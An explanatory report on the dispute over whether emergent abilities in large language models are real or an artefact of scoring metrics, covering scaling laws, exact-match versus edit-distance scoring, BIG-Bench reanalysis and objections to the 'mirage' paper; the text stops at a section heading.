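# The emergent-abilities "mirage" dispute: how outside researchers tested a claim about scale without access to frontier models

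## The claim that abilities appear suddenly with scale, and who could test it

The emergent-abilities dispute is about how large language models gain abilities as they grow. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, are programs that continue text. Machine-learning researchers on both sides accept that larger models are generally better. They disagree about whether some abilities appear suddenly, at a size nobody could have predicted, or develop gradually and only look sudden because of how researchers score the models' answers.

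Most of the argument is in two papers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered dozens of apparently sudden gains from earlier work. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of those gains came from how the models were scored, although they could not run most of the models themselves.

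### Loss, scale and scores

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and training it took about 3×10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOPs). A model's scale can be measured by either its parameter count or its training FLOPs.

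Parameter count and training compute usually rise together, but not always. Chinchilla, from Google's sister laboratory DeepMind, has a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher but used about as much compute, because DeepMind trained it on roughly four times as many tokens. The cleanest comparisons are therefore within one model family, a set of models of different sizes that a developer built and trained in nearly the same way. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens.

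The basic measure of how well a model predicts text is cross-entropy loss. For one token it is

loss = −log p(correct token)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Developers average this over a large body of text. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the correct token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Lower is better, and any shift of probability toward the correct token lowers the loss a little, even if the model's first choice is still wrong.

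Loss falls predictably with scale. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) plotted loss against training compute for their eight models and six much smaller ones. The points followed a power law with only small deviations. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion, so a developer can train some small models and extrapolate from them to estimate the loss of a far larger one.

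But almost everyone wants a model for tasks such as doing sums or answering questions about law, rather than for its loss. To test whether a model does these correctly, researchers set a task and apply a metric, the rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. A common metric for arithmetic gives one point if the whole answer is right and none otherwise. For multiple-choice questions, the usual metric gives a point when the model puts the most probability on the correct option. The tests in this dispute mostly use few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few worked examples before the question and gets no further training.

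Scores on a single task need not follow the loss. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. One task is a tiny part of everything a model can produce, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly. The comparison doesn't explain why performance on a task such as three-digit addition should jump at one size rather than another, and Ganguli and colleagues said they did not know when or why such changes happen. Jumps were also the exception from the start, as Brown and colleagues found relatively smooth improvement with size on most tasks.

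### What counts as an emergent ability

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a plot of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance, a pattern this report calls a jump, whatever its cause. The idea comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that quantitative changes in a system can produce qualitatively new behaviour.

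*Emergent* is also used more loosely for any ability that developers did not explicitly train for, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes in reviewing the literature. The dispute is about the narrower 2022 definition, which is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, gives it alongside the mirage objection.

Schaeffer and colleagues read two properties into the claim. The first is sharpness, meaning that the ability seems to go from absent to present almost at once. The second is unpredictability, meaning that it does so at a scale nobody foresaw. Either can occur without the other. A score might jump at a model size that the right formula would have predicted, or rise gradually from a starting point that nobody expected. The two properties also require different evidence. Showing sharpness requires models at closely spaced sizes, while showing unpredictability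 requires a serious but failed attempt to forecast the large model's performance from the small ones. The 2022 definition rules out only *simple* extrapolation of task scores, which leaves open whether a more sophisticated method would have worked.

A prominent example was arithmetic. One task in BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 language-model tests, covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3's score stays close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rises sharply at about 2×10^22 FLOPs (13 billion parameters). The score for LaMDA, Google's family of conversational models, follows the same pattern but rises at about 10^23 FLOPs (68 billion parameters), roughly five times as much compute. Wei and colleagues allow for such differences, saying that the threshold is not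 a fixed property of an ability and that better training data might lower it.

Ganguli and colleagues give GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition by model size. Every model under 6 billion parameters gets less than 1% right, the 13-billion model gets 8%, and the 175-billion model gets 80%. Nearly all of the rise falls between the last two models, one more than thirteen times the size of the other. OpenAI trained nothing in between, so the scores fit either a sudden jump or a gradual rise.

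The second well-known example is MMLU, an exam of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, working at several American universities, introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. They tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, a service that lets outsiders send prompts to the company's models. The four available sizes scored 25.9%, 24.9%, 26.0% and 43.9%, from smallest to largest. Among later models, Gopher scored 60% with 280 billion parameters (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021), and Chinchilla scored 67.6% with 70 billion (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022).

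Wei and colleagues plotted the three model families together and observed that models up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on average, while those between 70 and 280 billion did far better. They thought this might mean that answering knowledge questions across many subjects requires a model past some threshold. That may be true, but the tested model sizes are even further apart here than for arithmetic. The second-largest Gopher on their list has 7.1 billion parameters, nearly forty times fewer than the largest, and the second-largest Chinchilla also has 7.1 billion. Results like these can meet the definition of emergence, since the ability is absent at one size and present at another, but they cannot show that the change was sharp.

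Even the model sizes on the GPT-3 line are uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues took the three smaller API models to have 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, compared the API models' scores with those in the GPT-3 paper and found that 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion fit better. It called this evidence suggestive but not "ironclad". Schaeffer and colleagues also list these smaller sizes. If these are right, the largest GPT-3 model known to score near chance on MMLU was about half as big as its testers supposed, and the size ratio between it and the next model, where scores jumped, was about twice as large.

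### Why safety researchers cared

A developer can test the current model for dangerous abilities and extrapolate to the next one, but sudden jumps in ability would undermine that method. Tests would keep giving reassuring scores near zero until the ability appeared in a finished model, perhaps one already on sale. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might appear at scale without existing in smaller models, and that developers might struggle to anticipate them. In the "emergent risks" section of the emergence paper, Wei and colleagues mention inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the behaviours that future models might show. They also counted dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which no model yet beat chance, and called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence.

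There was little direct evidence that dangerous abilities appear suddenly. The reported jumps were in harmless tasks such as addition and exam questions. Ganguli and colleagues tested a more harmful ability by asking Anthropic's models to predict which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a task they think no language model should perform. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm built for the purpose. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Nobody had set out to give the model this ability, but its accuracy climbed with size and the paper reports no sudden leap. The experiment is therefore better evidence that harmful abilities can go unnoticed than that they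 appear suddenly.

The worry that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly was an inference from sudden jumps in harmless ones. If the scoring method produced those jumps, the inference lost much of its support, although a dangerous ability could still appear in a large model for some other reason.

### Who could run which models

A direct test of the claim requires a family of models in many sizes, some well below the supposed threshold and some above it. It also requires the models' raw outputs, so that researchers can score the same answers in more than one way. For most of the largest models at the time, only their developers had both. In early 2022, Ganguli and colleagues noted that the largest freely downloadable language models had between 6 and 20 billion parameters, one to two orders of magnitude fewer than industry's best models.

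Within the year, outsiders could download models as large as GPT-3. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford study of 30 models, includes two open models of about 175 billion parameters, Meta's OPT and the BigScience project's BLOOM. But the examples in the emergence paper came from other model families. In spring 2023, an outsider had the following for the families that paper relied on most.

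| Model family | Developer | Sizes listed in the emergence paper | What an outsider could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 8, from 125 million to 175 billion | Public queries to four sizes, for a fee |
| LaMDA | Google | 13, from 2.1 million to 137 billion | Outputs on BIG-Bench tasks, published through BIG-Bench, but no queries |
| PaLM | Google | 3, from 8 to 540 billion | Published results only |
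| Gopher | DeepMind | 4, from 417 million to 280 billion | Published results only |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 4, from 417 million to 70 billion | Published results only |

GPT-3 was the best case, but the four sizes that Schaeffer and colleagues list as available in March 2023 don't include the 13-billion-parameter model. The emergence paper puts the start of GPT-3's rise in arithmetic at that size, so outsiders could test models on either side of the threshold but not at it. Cost was a smaller obstacle. The Stanford study ran about 606,000 queries on the 175-billion-parameter model for $8,440, and a similar number on the smallest for $169.

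Being able to query a model is often not enough to compute its loss, which requires the probabilities behind its answers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out that many APIs do not return them. Google had never released PaLM in any form, so outsiders had only the scores it chose to publish. Several jumps in the emergence paper appear only in PaLM, and outsiders had to take those on trust.

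An *outsider* in this dispute is someone without frontier access, which is the ability to train, run or inspect the largest models of the day, including their unpublished outputs and smaller models from the same families. An outsider could still have ties to the laboratories. Of the emergence paper's sixteen authors, nine were at Google, three at DeepMind, three at Stanford and one at the University of North Carolina. The mirage paper's three authors were all in Stanford's computer science department, but their funders included Google, the National Science Foundation and other bodies, and they thanked Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the emergence paper's Stanford authors, for feedback.

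Ties to AI companies did not guarantee access to their models. Google helped pay for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, and Anthropic and Microsoft let the Stanford team run closed models for it, but the team had no access to PaLM, LaMDA, Gopher or Chinchilla. University researchers working through OpenAI's API were the first to report GPT-3's jump on MMLU, so a lack of access did not make people sceptical of sudden gains.

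## How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

The first part of the mirage paper is a short derivation that required no access to any model. It shows how a smooth fall in loss can produce a score that stays near zero and then climbs, and anyone can check it with a calculator.

Wei and colleagues had already written in the emergence paper that scoring long answers by exact match might make small, compounding gains look like emergence. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation. It did not explain why the intermediate steps of a multi-step answer should suddenly become better than random. Jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only picks a label and there is nothing to compound. Schaeffer and colleagues turned the idea into formulas and extended it to the classification tasks.

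### From loss to exact match

The derivation begins with a model family whose loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here the constant c is positive and the constant α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. When N equals c, the loss is 1. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and their argument would work with any smooth, predictable fall in loss.

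Since the loss is −log p, the probability of getting one token right is

p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Now suppose the correct answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact string match, the all-or-nothing score for a whole answer. If the model gets each token right with probability p, whatever happens to the others, its expected score is

exact match = p^L

The rival metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, so on average

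edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

This is a slight underestimate, because it counts wrong tokens but not surplus or missing ones. The important difference is that edit distance falls linearly as p rises, while exact match depends on p raised to a power.

Take c = 10^9, α = −0.4 and L = 5, values that merely keep the arithmetic simple.

| Parameters (N) | Loss per token | Probability of one correct token (p) | Exact match | Edit distance |
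|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 2.51 | 0.08 | 0.000004 | 4.6 |
| 10^9 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 3.2 |
| 10^10 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 10^11 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.7 |

Each row is a single model scored in two ways. By edit distance, every tenfold increase in size removes roughly one to one and a half errors, with no sudden jump. By exact match, the two smaller models score so low that both would appear to be at zero on an ordinary plot, while the third gets about one answer in seven right and the largest gets nearly half.

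In proportional terms, exact match improves fastest where the plot looks flat. It grows about 1,900-fold between the first and second models, 20-fold between the second and third, and only threefold after that. A logarithmic vertical axis would show this, since the logarithm of exact match is −L times the loss. A real test would probably not detect the early growth, because the smallest model would answer fewer than one in 250,000 questions correctly on average.

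Under this formula, longer answers shift the curve without making it steeper. Raising p to the power L has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(−1/α), which here is about 56. With model size on a logarithmic axis, the five-token curve is the one-token curve moved to the right. A model with 1 billion parameters gets one token right 37% of the time, and it takes 56 billion parameters to get five in a row right as often. Because exact-match accuracy starts to rise at larger model sizes, more of the tested models fall on the flat stretch before the rise. The steepness depends only on α. With α = −0.4, no tenfold increase in size can add more than about 33 percentage points.

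GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose more steeply than that, from 8% to 80% for a thirteenfold increase in size. With α at about −0.93, the formula still matches both scores and also gives scores below 1% for every model under 6 billion parameters, as GPT-3's smaller versions had. This is a weak test of the formula, because its two adjustable constants let it pass through any two rising scores, and only two of GPT-3's scores were far enough from zero to constrain it.

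### Thresholds in multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model's answer is a single choice. The usual metric, multiple choice grade, is 1 if the model's top option is correct and 0 if not. Schaeffer and colleagues compare it with the Brier score, the squared error between the model's probabilities and the true answer. For a question with two options, they write the Brier score as (1 − p)^2, where p is now the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Lower scores are better.

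Suppose four models of increasing size assign probabilities of 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60 to the correct option. Their Brier scores improve steadily, from 0.36 to 0.27, 0.23 and 0.16, but their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Only the change in probability from 0.48 to 0.52 affects the grade, and it is the smallest of the three changes.

This only partly answers Wei and colleagues' point about classification tasks. A task's score is an average over many questions. If the questions cross the halfway mark at very different model sizes, the average climbs gradually even though each question's grade flips abruptly. The average jumps only if many questions cross at about the same size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the general version, in which the score is the probability that some continuous hidden quantity exceeds a threshold. That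 probability can change sharply while the quantity shifts smoothly. How sharply it changes depends on how tightly the questions bunch together, which the derivation does not specify.

With more than two options, the grade also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a four-option question on which the model puts a probability of 0.4 on the correct answer. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the wrong options, at 0.2 each, the grade is 1. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, the grade is 0. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the probability of the correct answer.

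A model's loss can improve while its grade gets worse. Moving to a larger model might raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.2 and that of a wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.3. The loss on the correct answer falls, but the larger model gets the question wrong. So a smooth fall in loss does not guarantee a smooth rise in the model's preference for the correct option, and the mirage paper's account of multiple choice depends on both.

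Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that three factors can fully explain a sharp and unpredictable change. The main one is a metric that distorts the error rate, either by compounding it or by applying a threshold. The second is a test with too few questions to tell a small model's score from zero. The third is testing too few large models. In the worked example, leaving out the model with 10^10 parameters makes the scores go straight from 0.7% to 45%.

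### What the derivation assumes

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their assumption of independent token errors "is not true", and in an appendix that their assumption of a constant error rate is "empirically false". They keep the independence assumption because the resulting curves resemble the published ones, and the constant error rate because modelling how errors depend on one another was beyond the paper's scope.

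If a language model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, its chance of writing a particular five-token answer is exactly the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the earlier tokens being correct. (A model that always takes its most probable token writes the answer only if every correct token is the most probable one at its position.) But the assumption that all five probabilities equal p is doubtful. If a model always finishes a sum correctly once it has the first digit right, its five probabilities are p, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so its exact match score is p. In the worked example, the scores would be 0.08, 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, without the long flat start.

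Later experiments confirm that errors depend on one another, though not always in the same direction. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave five commercial models repetitive tasks of increasing length, such as adding long integers. If errors were independent, accuracy would fall exponentially with length. It fell faster than that on all 19 combinations of model and task, as if each extra step made the others less reliable.

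*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long chains of dependent software calls, found the opposite. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 94.9% of the individual steps. If steps succeeded independently, it would pass about 35% of 20-step chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of that gap comes from the grading, since a chain can pass without repeating every intermediate check. Both studies show that p^L is a rough guide to how errors accumulate. Because they vary task length rather than model size, they don't show whether the approximation gets better or worse as models get larger.

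The derivation also treats all questions as equally hard. The appendix replaces the average score with a figure computed from the average logarithm of the score, a step that Schaeffer and colleagues say "would make most mathematicians cry". For example, if a model is certain to get half of its questions right and has a 1% chance on each of the rest, its average is about 50%, but the shortcut gives 10%.

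None of this undermines the basic point that a metric can hide gradual progress. A more important issue is that the derivation assumes the test loss falls smoothly, continuously and predictably with model size. Schaeffer and colleagues support this assumption with scaling laws, but those describe the average loss over a large body of text, which would hardly change if the loss on three-digit sums fell abruptly.

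Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how a smooth average could consist entirely of jumps. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, each either learned or not. Some pieces are useful far more often than others, and these frequencies follow a power law. Larger networks learn more pieces, starting with those that are useful most often. Each new piece lowers the average loss by a small step, and the steps add up to a power law.

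"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested the idea that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes on individual tasks. It trained small networks on 500 variants of a puzzle, in which the network must tell whether three particular bits in a string add up to an odd or an even number. The average loss followed a power law as the networks grew, but each variant had a rough size below which networks did not learn it and above which they did.

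Results from real language models were more mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens in Pythia, an open model family from EleutherAI. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found stronger evidence of steps. They trained 60 models, from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters, and tracked single tokens across them. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, fell over a limited range of sizes and levelled off, while the average over all tokens followed a power law. They fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve of adjustable width, so a good fit does not prove that every drop was abrupt. But the fits are enough to show that researchers cannot infer the loss on a given task from the average.

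The worked example also assumes that loss falls much faster than the average loss measured in Pythia. Michaud and colleagues found an exponent of about −0.08 there, so a tenfold increase in parameters cut average loss by about 17%. The worked example uses −0.4, which cuts loss by 60%, and matching GPT-3's addition scores takes about −0.93. Loss may well fall faster on sums than on ordinary text. The scaling laws don't establish this, but it is a reasonable guess, because a sum has one right answer and much of ordinary text is unpredictable for any model.

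If the loss on a task falls abruptly, changing the metric will not remove the jump. Suppose the probability of a correct token rises from 0.1 to 0.95 between two neighbouring model sizes. On a five-token answer, the edit distance then drops from 4.5 to 0.25, as suddenly as exact match changes. The derivation assumes smooth improvement from the start, so whether edit distance improves smoothly has to be checked in actual models.

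The derivation proves that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced any of the published ones. Zhao concludes that a sharp score is not enough to distinguish a threshold in the metric from a new mechanism inside the model, and adds that both may be present at once. Schaeffer and colleagues call the hypothesis of discrete pieces very interesting, and they allow that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly while others only look abrupt because of the metric. To tell which explanation applies to a particular task, researchers need the outputs of the models whose scores jumped.

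### Barak's objection

The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers an analogy for the mirage paper's argument in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory. An athlete is training to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The height she can reach rises gradually, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. Anyone who records only whether she clears it will see a sudden new ability and miss the steady progress that measuring the height of her jumps would show.

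Barak admires the paper and accepts that many abrupt curves disappear under a different metric. But he does not think all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. Reasoning in particular often takes a long series of steps, and one mistake can throw off everything after it. In such cases the steep curve reflects the task itself, and a smoother metric measures a different achievement.

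A modest-looking improvement in accuracy at each step can turn a system that almost never finishes a long task into one that nearly always does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same product rule as a baseline and notes that a system with a 99% chance of getting each step right has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 90% per step, its chance would be about 0.07%, and at 99.9% it would be 93%. Jason Wei argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for a task like arithmetic, people want an exact answer.

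Schaeffer and colleagues could accept all this and still hold that the jump was predictable. Someone who knows the error rate per step and the number of steps can calculate when the success rate will rise sharply. Barak's second point answers that reply by arguing that, for many tasks, we may not know how to split the work into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved the task. Then even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we might not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can't.

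He also mentions his own research on networks learning a puzzle much like Michaud and colleagues'. In that work, the loss itself dropped abruptly during training, as did the error rate. The gradual progress showed up only in the network's internal weights, and finding it required knowing which weights to examine.

This objection shifts the dispute from how sharply abilities improve to whether the improvement can be predicted, and it is much weaker for arithmetic than for other tasks. The steps in an addition problem are the digits of the answer. Because these steps are known in advance, a tester can measure how often a small model gets each one right. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for writing a long program or proving a theorem.

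## Reanalysing the published benchmark scores

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for evidence in BIG-Bench that metrics had created the published jumps. Researchers across the field had contributed its tasks, on subjects from physics to social bias, and its public repository records each tested model's scores. Ye, Fu and colleagues (*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, 2023) extracted more than 56,000 scores from the repository, covering 51 models from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI.

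Schaeffer and colleagues counted the BIG-Bench metrics under which jumps appeared, which required only the published scores. They also rescored some of LaMDA's published BIG-Bench answers with a different metric.

### Counting jumps by metric

Each item counted is a triplet of one task, one metric and one model family. For example, three-digit arithmetic, exact string match and GPT-3 make one triplet, and its data are the scores of GPT-3 models of increasing size. Schaeffer and colleagues reason that if a jump reflects a real change in the models, it should appear under every reasonable metric for the same task and family. But jumps should appear mainly under a few metrics that compound errors or apply a threshold if the metric creates them.

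To search for jumps automatically, they borrowed a formula from the paper that introduced BIG-Bench:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model size to the next. The sign is positive if the highest score comes at a larger size than the lowest. The denominator is roughly the size of a typical step, so the result is large when the total gain is many times that size, as happens when nearly all the gain comes in one step.

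| Scores, from smallest model to largest | Total gain | Typical step | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 4 |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03, 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 48 |
| 0.02, 0.07, 0.02, 0.07, 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 9.6 |
| 0.020, 0.021, 0.020, 0.021, 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 30 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 8.5 |

The formula works as intended in the first two rows, giving 4 for an even climb and 48 for a flat line with a jump at the end. The third row has the same final score as the second, but noisier earlier scores cut the result to 9.6. In the fourth row, the largest model gets only 5% of answers right, yet the result is still 30 because the smaller models' scores barely differ. The result depends as much on how flat the curve was before the rise as on the height of the rise.

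The emergence score also fails for model families with few sizes. PaLM has three, which gives only two steps, and the median of two squared steps is their average. The score therefore cannot exceed 2. An even climb scores 2, while a flat line followed by a jump scores 1.4, so no cutoff could make the score pick out jumps within PaLM.

By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence on any task. Schaeffer and colleagues name three of the five: exact string match, multiple choice grade and ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures how many words an answer shares with reference answers in the same order.

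In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object to the cutoff. They say the analysis counted only emergence scores above 100, and they think scores from 20 to 100 might reasonably qualify too. They also give the example in the table's last row, where a jump from 20% to 90% scores only 8.5. The objection is fair, since even the second row's score of 48 would miss the cutoff. A lower cutoff might have added to the five metrics, but Berti and colleagues did not redo the count.

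Schaeffer and colleagues recognised that the formula only suggests emergence, so they repeated the count with human judgements. Jason Wei, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, had listed the examples known to him, including 67 BIG-Bench tasks and 51 MMLU subjects. To compile the BIG-Bench entries, two of the emergence paper's authors went through all 210 tasks and agreed on which ones jumped. They found 25 that first jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and 42 on which every model scored near chance until PaLM. Performance improved smoothly on another 58 tasks, no model beat chance on 45, and the other 40 fit none of these categories.

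With these annotations, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and multiple choice grade and exact string match accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

The annotations also depend on deciding what counts as "near-random", which Wei and colleagues admit is subjective. At least one BIG-Bench task, on the periodic table, shows the difficulty. The mirage paper uses it to illustrate a published emergent ability, but the emergence paper lists it as improving smoothly.

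The PaLM group also mixes differences in scale with differences between model families. On 14 of its 42 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although both were bigger and had used more training compute. Neither the metric nor scale explains this difference, and Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

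### How common the two metrics are

The meaning of the 92% figure depends on what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If 92% of all tasks used them, jumps scattered at random across the benchmark would produce the same result. The mirage paper does not give this base rate, and Berti and colleagues, who criticise the count on other grounds, do not raise the issue.

Ye and colleagues nearly supply the figure. They kept only scores whose preferred metric was exact string match, multiple choice grade or ROUGE-L-Sum, which retained 93% of the records. If the same share holds for tasks, about 62 of 67 jumps scattered at random would fall under these three metrics. In the annotations, at least 62 fall under two of them, counting one case per task.

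The comparison is rough because it sets three metrics against two and counts records, so a task with many subtasks weighs more than a task with one. Ye and colleagues had also dropped the tasks that run as computer programs, which may use unusual metrics more often. If ROUGE-L-Sum turned out to be very common, jumps would be somewhat over-represented under the other two metrics, but there is no sign of a strong concentration in the available figures.

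The count of 5 metrics in 39 has the same weakness. In Ye and colleagues' data, the other 36 metrics share only 7% of the records. Several have names, such as "gender_minority_bias_score" and "targets_reached", that suggest they were devised for a single task. A metric used in only one or two tasks has few chances to show a jump, whatever causes jumps.

Many tasks also improve smoothly under these same metrics. Every task in Ye and colleagues' final data uses one of the three metrics, including two tasks that BIG-Bench marks as improving almost linearly, one on factual questions and one on grammatical forms such as plurals. This is consistent with the derivation, which allows for gradual curves when answers are short or when questions cross the threshold at different model sizes, but it means that the choice of metric alone cannot explain why some tasks jump and others do not.

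The subjects of the tasks also leave the cause of the jumps uncertain. If the main cause were errors compounding over long answers, many of the jumps should have been in arithmetic. But Wei and colleagues found that arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares of emergent tasks. The highest shares were in analogical reasoning, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Multi-step tasks were unusually likely to show no improvement. This could be because longer answers delay the rise until models are larger, or because the models lacked the ability.

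A better test would keep the task and the models fixed and change only the metric. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and Schaeffer and colleagues take the lack of jumps under other metrics as support for their view. But Wei and colleagues judged each task once, not once per metric, and BIG-Bench assigns each task a single preferred metric. If nobody checked a task for a jump under a second metric, the lack of a listed jump under that metric is not evidence of smooth improvement.

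### Whether chance could produce the jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some jumps may be due to chance, since anyone who examines enough triplets of task, metric and model family will find a few such jumps. They suspect that researchers had not corrected for this. They estimate that BIG-Bench alone contains about a million triplets, from at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families.

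The arithmetic is wrong, since 220 × 40 × 10 is 88,000. Even that figure is probably too high for the published jumps, because the benchmark has about 40 preferred metrics in total but only one for each task. Counting only preferred metrics gives about 2,200 combinations of task and family. These are not all independent, because the six families in Ye and colleagues' data include one set of Google models twice, with two settings for how randomly the models choose words.

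Even with fewer comparisons, a model can still score well by luck, particularly on a short test. A model guessing at random between two options will get at least 21 of 32 questions right (66%) about 5.5% of the time, but it will practically never reach 66% on a test of 1,000 questions. The logical arguments task on the emergent list has only 32 questions, and Wei and colleagues warn that this may make its scores noisy. Ye and colleagues discarded every subtask with fewer than 100 questions.

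But luck is a poor explanation for the best-known cases. Guessing almost never gives the right answer to a three-digit sum, so a model cannot reach 50% by chance, however many triplets researchers examine. Chance jumps also would not tend to recur in unrelated model families, but the jump in arithmetic appears in both GPT-3 and LaMDA.

Ye and colleagues provide further evidence that the jumps are not due to chance. They trained a small neural network to predict missing BIG-Bench scores from the remaining ones, and one of the tasks it predicted best was a variant of arithmetic with a pronounced jump. They think the network had learned the pattern from other models, or from the same models with a different number of worked examples in the prompt. Random noise in one set of scores could not be predicted from another set in this way. Filling gaps is much easier than forecasting, however. When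 they withheld every score from the largest PaLM model, their predictor explained only about 15% of the variation in that model's results.

### Changing LaMDA's metric

The second part of the reanalysis keeps the task and the models fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumps when measured by multiple choice grade, and rescored its answers with the Brier score (lower is better). The jumps disappeared, and performance improved gradually with model size.

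This is the most direct evidence in the reanalysis, but it covers only four tasks and does not include PaLM, which accounts for most of the emergent tasks. Berti and colleagues argue that scores on one of the four, on Swahili and English proverbs, did not jump under the original metric either.

Du and colleagues (2024) raise a more serious objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, where they argue that a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at the task, because the score also improves when a model that can't do the task becomes less confident.

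A model's Brier score can improve even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model picks one of two options at random on each question and gives it a probability of 0.99. Its average Brier score is about 0.49. If it gives its random pick a probability of only 0.6, the average is 0.26, and if it always splits its probability evenly, the score is 0.25. The score improves by almost half from the first case to the last, although the probabilities are unrelated to the right answer in all three cases and the model gets half of the questions right in both of the first two.

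Du and colleagues therefore define chance level as the score a model would get by giving every option equal probability. They calculate it as 0.25 for two of the LaMDA tasks, and 0.1875 and 0.16 for the other two, which have more options. By their reading of the published plots, only the largest LaMDA model beats chance on any of the four tasks. These figures assume that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the usual Brier score by the number of options. Du and colleagues infer this because one of the smallest model's scores would otherwise be implausibly low.

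If they are right, the smooth curves don't establish whether the smaller models were gradually learning the tasks. A model that puts 0.99 on its choice and is right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.39, worse than if it had split its probability evenly, even though it is right more often than chance. The score for guessing is also another threshold on a smooth curve, so a curve that crosses it only at the largest size could still have been predictable from the earlier points.

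### The emergence paper's own rescoring

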